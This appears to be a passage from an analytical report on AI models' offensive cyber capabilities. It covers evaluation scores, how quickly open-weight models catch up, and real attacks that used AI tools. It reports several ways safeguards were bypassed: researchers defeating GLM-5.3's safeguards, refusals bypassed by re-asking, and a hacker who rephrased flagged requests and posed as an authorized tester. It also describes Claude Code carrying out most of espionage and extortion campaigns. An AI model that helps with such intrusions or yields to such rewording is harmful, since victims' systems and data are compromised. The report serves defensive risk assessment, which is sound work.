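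The weakest step in an attack can change within months. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the older GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model had knowledge of the individual techniques but couldn't reliably order and adapt them during a long operation. A gang using that model needed a person to plan the attack. With GPT-6 Astra, it could leave most of the planning to the model and spend what it would have paid that person on avoiding detection.

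Partial results are useful to attackers too. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones in April, so a skilled person who took over where it got stuck would have had about ten steps left on average. AISI thinks a human steering the model could improve its results on Zero Energy, but it didn't measure by how much.

An attacker can also learn which defenses work only because getting past them is tedious or takes rare skill. Spreading the clinic's records across a dozen old computers, each with its own strange file format, only makes the thief's work tedious, and a model can do that work overnight for a few dollars. A backup that isn't connected to any network is a real barrier, because a stranger can't delete it over the internet, however patient they are.

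The V8 exploit that worked almost every time is an example from a much better-protected product. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's designers, had privately discussed the same plan of attack with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the flaw, but they quickly dropped it because it was too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out without any published description. Until then, the attack's difficulty had protected V8 from it.

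RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which people had eight hours to solve hacking puzzles and could ask chatbots based on the best models of August 2025 for help. The harder puzzles were very difficult even for participants with some background in security. RAND reports that people without any expertise can now solve all the puzzles by using an agent such as Claude Code. A company that relied on few people having that skill has lost that protection. But RAND notes that puzzles of this kind don't measure what defenders gain from the same models.

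Attackers can also learn from a model's upper limit where an attack is likely to fail. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is a widely used program for transferring data, and its developers had already checked it with other AI tools. An attacker can infer that a neglected booking program is a better place to start than popular, heavily checked code.

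Knowing a model's upper limit also helps attackers decide whether to act now or wait. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so anyone who spent the summer using it against a similar network probably wasted their money. Waiting would have been better, because GPT-6 Astra became available to the public on September 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). However, public users face safeguards that AISI's testers had disabled. Attackers who want an open-weight model have to wait longer, although on AISI's narrow tasks the open-weight GLM-5.2 performs about as well as the best models released four months before it.

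Once a model can do the job, falling prices are a weaker reason to wait. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy at a median cost of $429 and in a median time of 42.6 hours. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks later, the medians were $168 and 15.4 hours. A gang that waited for the newer model would have saved $261 per attack. But if it planned to exploit the clinics' photograph flaw, it would have lost the 3,000 clinics that install the patch in the first month. Waiting makes more sense for a gang that targets only the 2,000 clinics that never install it, as long as no rival attacks them first.

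### Why published ceilings are uncertain

A published result shows what a model did with one scaffold and one budget, usually measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). An attacker may use a larger budget and more scaffolding.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured how a bigger budget changes a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate. The length is the time a human expert would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, at a 50% success rate, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus also estimates that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, progress would take about ten months to produce the same gain:

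```
10.5 / 3.1 ≈ 3.4, which is about 1.76 doublings
1.76 × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months
```

An attacker who pays for ten million tokens instead of two million can therefore get a result today that would otherwise have to wait for next year's models. The additional eight million tokens would cost only about $18 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which used 73.1 million tokens for $168.

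Attackers also don't need technical skill to get better results by using more tokens. In AISI's earlier comparison of seven models on its ranges, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the gains had not leveled off at 100 million. When AISI measures time horizons, it allows only 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, including one that would take an expert 12 hours. This test therefore can't show the most the model can do.

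AISI's time horizons also use an 80% success rate, which suits an employer who needs dependable work. For an attacker who can retry unnoticed, 50% is enough, since five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. A model can usually do longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%, so the 80% time horizon understates what this attacker can do with it.

The scaffold can matter more than the budget. Riegler and colleagues describe an extreme case in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines that they had written, then searched it with a tiny model that runs on an ordinary laptop. The full scaffold included a search for suspicious code patterns, handmade test inputs and software that detects crashes. With it, the system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. Without the handmade parts, the model didn't trigger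 any crashes, although it pointed to the right line of code for two flaws.

This doesn't mean that a scaffold can raise any model from zero to nine. The researchers had refined theirs on the same nine flaws through five versions, and conventional tools did nearly all the work. Another part of the system had already found the one flaw credited to the model. The experiment does show that an attacker can't tell from a single score whether to copy the model or the scaffold. Someone who downloaded the tiny model because of the perfect score wouldn't get that result from the model alone.

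A model's name can be misleading because versions that share it can differ in ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones twice as often as the April version that AISI first tested. Epoch AI found that people who called the model no better than GPT-5.5 had often looked at results from an early version.

Some testing errors make a model's upper limit look too high. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench fell to 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included information about the older ones. Either way, the lower figure is a better guide to what an attacker could do with new flaws. On Zero Energy, a mistake in the network's setup let the models impersonate computers inside it, so they didn't have to break into the outer machines first. If AISI had caught the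 mistake, the attack would have been longer and perhaps less successful.

Published results also lag behind the models developers have in-house. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", so for a time its unreleased model was probably well ahead of anything it sold. Anthropic likewise used an early version of Mythos internally for six weeks before announcing it.

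The developers chose to disclose these gaps, so undisclosed gaps may be longer. An attacker gains nothing directly from a model that a company hasn't released. But knowing that the model exists helps an attacker decide whether to wait, and it gives a state with skilled spies a reason to try to steal it.

### Whether the tests resemble real attacks

Critics have long objected that scores like these reveal little about actual danger. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a model's ability is only one part of the risk, which also depends on whether attackers adopt it and how much harm they can do with it. Its main example is phishing, which was probably never limited by criminals' ability to write the emails. ChatGPT could write fluent fraudulent emails from November 2022, but the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in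 phishing in 2023. Another organization's count of phishing dropped suddenly that year, apparently because a service that gave away free web addresses had closed.

They also point out that attackers usually prefer simple methods. Researchers spent a decade studying subtle changes to images that fool recognition software, while people who wanted to fool it in practice did things like wearing a mask. By this argument, a gang that can get into a clinic's network with a stolen password has no use for a model that can beat Zero Energy.

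A related complaint is that AISI's April results don't show how Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended system, because the test network The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

The December results partly resolve this, because two models got through every time even though Zero Energy had good security design and automated protection on its machines. It is no longer reasonable to say that models succeed only where somebody has left them a way in. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold.

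But according to Zorz, the network had no security team and no people or AI systems to respond to an intrusion. The goal was to obtain a stored password, and the testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects them. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organizations rely on. These differences from real targets could make an attack either easier or harder.

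How much a security team would have changed depends on how fast it notices an intruder. Suppose it has a 5% chance of doing so in each hour of an attack:

| Run on Zero Energy | Duration | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 45% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 76% |

The 5% is invented, and a model that had to avoid detection might work more slowly. The calculation still shows that faster models can become harder to catch without getting better at hiding. Irregular's evasion score, which hardly changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, would not reflect this advantage of speed.

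The point about simple methods has held up better. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that make attackers adopt a technology: it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy enough for beginners to use, and helps them avoid defenses. The newest models seem to do well on the first two, since an attack on a network like Zero Energy costs less than $200 in model fees and an attacker can run many copies at the same time. RAND's results suggest that beginners can use them too. The evidence that they help attackers avoid defenses is weak. AI-written phishing also met most of these conditions but didn't produce a visible wave of attacks, so meeting most of them doesn't guarantee adoption.

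A gang that already makes money from the 2,000 unpatched clinics can therefore ignore Zero Energy. The results matter more to attackers who want something from a particular well-run organization, such as a drug company's research, and who previously needed a team of experts to get it. Such an organization may have installed every patch and also relied on being too hard to attack. Britain's NCSC meant its December warning for all organizations, but those that relied on being hard to attack have the most to reconsider.

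## How long a restricted capability stays restricted

A gang that wants to use a model without safeguards or a developer watching has to wait for one with open weights. To estimate this wait, called the diffusion lag, researchers take a new open-weight model, find the earlier closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights) that did about as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model from June matches a closed one from February, the lag is four months.

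The method can measure a lag only after somebody has caught up with the closed model, so any forecast for a newer closed model assumes that the next lag will be about as long as the last one.

### AISI's count

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a finished program does. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security. The hardest eight usually require someone with at least ten years' experience. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

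The two open-weight models came from Chinese developers:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

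AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. GLM-5.2 is the right one to judge by because attackers need only one good model. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. Results for a later open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, suggest that planning was at least part of the problem. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 kept track of a long attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2.

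The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If V4-Pro succeeded at a harder task only 5% of the time, 45 independent attempts would still give a 90% chance of at least one success.

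AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, so its count may overstate the lag for an attacker with a fixed budget, who could make more attempts with a cheaper model. But extra attempts don't help if the cheaper model can't do the task at all, and harder tasks cost more per attempt.

AISI also notes that it ran the open-weight models through other companies' computers, so real costs may differ from the advertised prices. It didn't tune its tools or instructions to these models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again, so safeguards hardly affected the results.

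The most important limit is that the matching closed models all came out by February 2026, before the large jump AISI saw in April with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce that jump.

### Other estimates and the test of Kimi K3

Other organizations used different tests and got similar numbers. Lyptus Research estimated that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also estimated that the best models' time horizon doubles about every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

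The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also compared GLM-5.2 with earlier models in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that the model matches Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, a lag of four months, but is closer overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. An attacker who judged GLM-5.2 by its general reputation would have underestimated its cybersecurity ability.

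On July 23, the UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives partial credit for steps toward a full exploit.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
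| Flaws exploited to the point of full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The testers had disabled the US models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results from them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also points out that K3's overall cybersecurity rating is uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

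These results are compatible with a lag of only a few months. When the best closed models suddenly improve, the gap in ability widens at once, even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind. Four to seven months before K3's release was December to March, before Mythos Preview. A model that matched the best closed models of that period would do poorly on the hardest exploits, as K3 did.

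K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview in April. An attacker who can tolerate repeated failures therefore had an open-weight model capable of the whole attack less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced. One success in ten runs gives only a rough estimate of how often the attack would work.

### When open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview

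Adding AISI's 4 to 7 months to April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gives a date between August 7 and November 7.

On August 14, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where Anthropic had reported 83% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested the model, then released them.

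GLM-5.3 was weaker at building exploits than at finding flaws. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. Even so, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with Mythos Preview's ability to build complete exploits "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

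Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think its rival's model is dangerous, but researchers at Epoch AI found something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 attacked six recent releases of Firefox, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read the files on a victim's computer and steal saved passwords. The fixes served as hints, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model finds flaws by itself.

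Long attacks were harder for GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten long scenarios. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index of cybersecurity tests and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. By the end of summer, then, attackers had an open-weight model close to Mythos Preview in some skills but not all.

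Moonshot narrowed the remaining gap with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. Martin (2026) reports the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small company network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither could take over Zero Energy, which two newer OpenAI models had beaten. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model never refused.

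Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and no defenders were watching the networks. But Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview, so by November anyone could probably download a model as good as Mythos Preview at attacking a network. The table lists three cases in which an open-weight model did what a Mythos model had already done, with the delay measured to the release of the open weights.

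| Result | Closed model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes The Last Ones at least once | Mythos Preview, April 7 | Kimi K3, late July | 3.6 months |
| Scores above 0.8 on CyberGym | Mythos Preview, April 7 | GLM-5.3, late August | 4.7 months |
| Completes Doing Life at least once | Mythos 5, June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, early November | 4 to 5 months |

AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, so its July estimate also fit the April jump, although AISI had been right not to promise that it would. In April, Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to have similar models in six to 18 months. Similar open-weight models arrived in about six months or less.

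GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, became available to the public on September 3. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one will match it between January and early April 2027. According to Martin, Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models sometime in 2027.

Not everyone who can download such a model can run it. K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up almost 3,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and needs about 320 gigabytes. A gang can rent enough computers to run either model, but the company renting them out may notice what the gang is doing.

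### What Moonshot removed from its model

Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. Without this step, the model could have been even better at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's measurements on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

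| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the material | 90.5% |

The removal roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But most of the improvement over K3 survived. With the material, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points; without it, the score rose by 47.7, or 83% as much. The two models came out 99 days apart. If progress had been steady over that time, the loss of 9.5 points would have set Moonshot back by

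```
99 days × 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 16 days
```

That estimate is probably too low, because the last few tasks on a test are usually the hardest, but it suggests a delay of weeks, not years. The delay is most likely this short because exploiting software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep improving.

Leaving material out of training is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Someone with the weights can easily remove a trained refusal, but teaching the model an ability it never learned takes suitable data and some expertise. An attacker could avoid that work by using V4.1-Flash, which was better at these tasks by Moonshot's own count. One developer's restraint therefore limits attackers only while no other developer offers a better model.

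### The routes by which a capability spreads

The lag between public releases reflects the average effect of everything that helps followers catch up. Some attackers can also take a shortcut that doesn't show up in release dates.

**Independent development** can give another company the same capability without the first developer's help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and did slightly better on AISI's hardest narrow tasks, averaging a 71.4% success rate against 68.6%, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. OpenAI could not have built the model in the few weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, so it must already have been close to this level of capability. This supports Anthropic's explanation that the skills came from general progress in coding and reasoning.

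Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cybersecurity skills "developed faster than we expected" as the company increased its later training. Axios reports that Z.ai had also deliberately let the model practice finding flaws in controlled environments, so the skills were not purely accidental.

Cheaper training lets more developers reach a capability that the leader already has. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai didn't repeat the first and most general stage of training. Later training alone more than doubled the model's results on exploit tests within two months. GLM-5.3 also scores much higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, with about a ninth of the parameters. Staying in the lead costs two to three and a half times as much each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Followers can reach last year's level for less, as Meta did when it copied GPT-3.

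**Distillation** means training one model on another's answers. A company can collect those answers on a large scale, as Alibaba did with 151 million queries to Claude. A White House memorandum of April 23 asserted that models copied this way look comparable to the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was no longer reliably true, citing GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills.

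For Kimi K3 the evidence is suggestive at best. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Fable, a public Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits, as one would expect if it had learned from a model whose safeguards block questions about exploits. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 was also far behind in mathematics, which blocked questions about hacking can't explain. Three months later, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks, so the company evidently had another way to teach the skill.

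If distillation (training a model on another model's answers) helps rivals catch up, restricting access to a model protects it from copying better than safeguards alone. Someone who wants to copy a publicly sold model can open thousands of accounts, but only about 50 approved organizations could use Mythos Preview. Rivals still caught up after the usual lag of 4 to 7 months, which suggests that they didn't need its answers to do so.

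**Illicit resale of access** involves no lag, because the buyer uses the restricted model itself. The closest known case with Mythos is the online group that got in through a contractor's access, though its members apparently kept that access to themselves. A reseller could serve many criminals from a few accounts, and the developer may know little about who is behind them. In June, the US government required licenses for giving foreigners access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

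For models on public sale, an attacker may not need a reseller. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 while presenting the work as an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and carried on. A list of approved users would have stopped this person where filters on the requests failed.

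**Stolen weights** would also let a thief skip the lag, though none of the Mythos incidents of 2026 is known to have involved them. The size of the files makes theft harder to hide. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying a model as large as K3.1 Pro would take almost three days, and the developer would have that long to notice.

Someone who stole a frontier model would have no reason to announce the theft, so the lag that AISI and others measure is the longest that defenders should count on. The actual lag may be much shorter for an organization that expects a capable state to target it. A dental clinic can rely on the measured lag more safely, because a state that had stolen a frontier model would be unlikely to risk revealing the theft by attacking dentists.

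### Whether the delay is worth having

In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner called the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She argued that containing a capability indefinitely is unrealistic, because it keeps getting cheaper for later developers to match it. But the delay gives everyone else time to prepare. By this standard, a restriction can be worthwhile even if everyone knows it will fail within a year.

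For Mythos Preview, the buffer lasted 143 days, from April 7 until late August, if GLM-5.3 counts as its equal, or about 210 days, until early November, if only K3.1 Pro does. Fasano and colleagues argue that Anthropic's partners used the time well because they found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model. That count does not show whether all the flaws could be repaired in time.

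In June, Uren called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He thought free models had already become very useful to expert attackers and that ordinary break-ins no longer needed a frontier model. He wanted governments to prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and to spend less effort on export bans and strict safeguards.

Uren's evidence supports the claim about ordinary break-ins. It doesn't show that restricting Mythos was pointless in June, because the open-weight models of that time were much less capable. A month later, Kimi K3 still couldn't take full control through any of the 41 V8 flaws, while Mythos Preview had done so with 21. Uren also conceded that attackers could not simply tell an open-weight model to carry out a whole campaign. For attackers who needed new exploits against well-protected software, the restriction still mattered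 that summer, but it mattered much less after K3.1 Pro.

Uren also disagrees with Toner less than the title of his article suggests. Both expect the capability to spread and want defenders to prepare for that. They differ on whether a few months of delay justify the restriction's drawbacks, and the answer depends on who bears them.

Developers of open-weight models say that restrictions hurt small defenders. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued advanced cyber defense tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source maintainers, rather than controlled by a few companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both companies were defending the way they sell their products. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had less at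 stake. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier view of the danger after a wave of serious flaws became public in October. He still took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that defenders were responding.

Z.ai's own two-week delay was a short buffer of the same kind. It gave selected partners time to try the model on their most important programs, but a clinic whose technician visits once a month might not have installed any updates in that time.

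A restriction can also cut off the defenders it was meant to help. When Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, while attackers using open-weight models were unaffected. Like the clinics, which never had access to a restricted model, those defenders could then use the buffer only to install other people's patches and replace old equipment.

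## How soon attacks follow new capabilities

The start of an adoption lag is easier to date than its end. Developers release models and tools on a known day, but attackers don't announce when they start using them, so the date of the first real attack usually comes from whoever happened to notice it.

### Attacks with commercial models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to run most of a campaign. It had noticed the activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation. People still had to check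 Claude's findings because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

The lag was about four months from Claude Code's general release in May 2025, or seven from its limited preview in February. The group may have started before Anthropic noticed, which would shorten the lag. Anthropic could read the group's requests, so its account of what the model did is good evidence. The attribution to China is harder to check, because Anthropic published few technical details that other security teams could compare with their own records.

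At least one criminal had been quicker. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it, potentially affecting at least 17 organizations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. These attacks came two or three months after the tool's general release and before the espionage campaign became public.

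Also in November 2025, Google described a case involving an open-weight model. That June, Russian state hackers attacked targets in Ukraine with malicious software that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to generate its commands. Alibaba had released that version of the model seven months before the attacks.

By spring 2026 such cases were no longer rare. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several unconnected cases involving lone criminals, ransomware groups and state spies. Some criminals relied on Claude Code for weeks at a time. The hacker who told Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 that the work was an authorized security test was active in the same period. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Uren described the case in June, so at most six months passed between the model's release and its use in the attack.

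The clearest example of a weak attacker who got far with AI comes from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Its *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking individual or small group took over more than 600 firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a network, in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attackers got in through control pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login check, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. In several organizations they also copied the complete password database. AWS doesn't name the AI services they used, so nobody can calculate a lag for this case.

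### Attacks with published testing tools

Some penetration testers build AI scaffolds for their work and publish them for free. An attacker can use the same tools on a clinic's defenses without the owner's permission, and they work just as well.

HexStrike AI, which connects a language model to more than a hundred existing security programs, appeared in the summer of 2025. In early September, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums claimed to be using it against Citrix network devices, days after Citrix had disclosed flaws in them. Forum members like to boast, so this is weak evidence of an actual attack. More than a year later, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) provided better evidence by naming HexStrike among the tools the agency had seen attackers use, but it did not say when the agency first saw HexStrike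 used.

Artex is a tool that takes a goal in ordinary words, splits it into steps and has AI agents carry them out, using whatever model the operator connects. A Chinese security engineer published it on the code-sharing site GitHub. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August 2026, while *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) dates it to July. The FBI's alert of November 13, reprinted in *FBI warning* (JC Post, 2026), traces malicious use back to at least August. Attackers therefore began using Artex less than two months after its release, and possibly within days.

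Attackers used Artex against financial institutions in South Korea and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another group compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 customers. The FBI doesn't say how many sign-ins succeeded. According to Greig, Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

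On October 22, the European Commission detected the first signs of an attack. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days, although the Commission had taken some services offline itself as a precaution. A spokesperson confirmed on November 19 that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, but didn't name it. The news site Politico reported that CERT-EU, the emergency security team of the EU's institutions, had linked the attack to Artex. Martin reports that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and did not know of any ransom demand.

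| Case | Tool | Available | First known attack | Lag | Source | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organizations | Claude Code | May 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | 4 months | Anthropic | Strong for the tool; one company's judgment for the state |
| Extortion of at least 17 possible victims | Claude Code | May 2025 | July or August 2025 | 2–3 months | Anthropic | Strong for the tool; criminal not named |
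| Russian attacks in Ukraine | Qwen2.5-Coder | November 2024 | June 2025 | 7 months | Google | Fairly strong; Ukraine's security team also suspected Russia |
| Claimed attacks on Citrix devices | HexStrike AI | Summer 2025 | Late August 2025 | 2 months at most | Check Point | Weak; forum claims |
| Over 600 firewalls | Unnamed commercial models | Unknown | January 11, 2026 | Unknown | AWS | Strong for the use of AI; attacker not named |
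| Break-ins disguised as authorized tests | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | By June 2026 | 6 months at most | Uren | Fairly strong for the models |
| Earliest Artex attacks | Artex | July or August 2026 | August 2026 | Under 2 months | JC Post | Strong for the tool; many attackers |
| ConnectWise customers | Artex | July or August 2026 | By mid-November 2026 | Under 5 months | Greig | Microsoft blames state-backed hackers |
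| European Commission | Artex | July or August 2026 | October 22, 2026 | 2–4 months | Martin | AI use confirmed; Artex second-hand; attackers unknown |

The known lags range from less than two months to seven months, and any of them could be shorter if earlier attacks went unnoticed. But the table overstates how eagerly attackers adopt new tools, because it can't include the tools they tried and dropped or never tried, which a fair average would have to count.

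None of the nine cases is known to have depended on an ability that first appeared with Mythos. The lags in these cases therefore show how soon attackers adopt a convenient tool. Attackers may take much longer to learn to use a model's newest and most difficult skills.

### What officials saw in 2026

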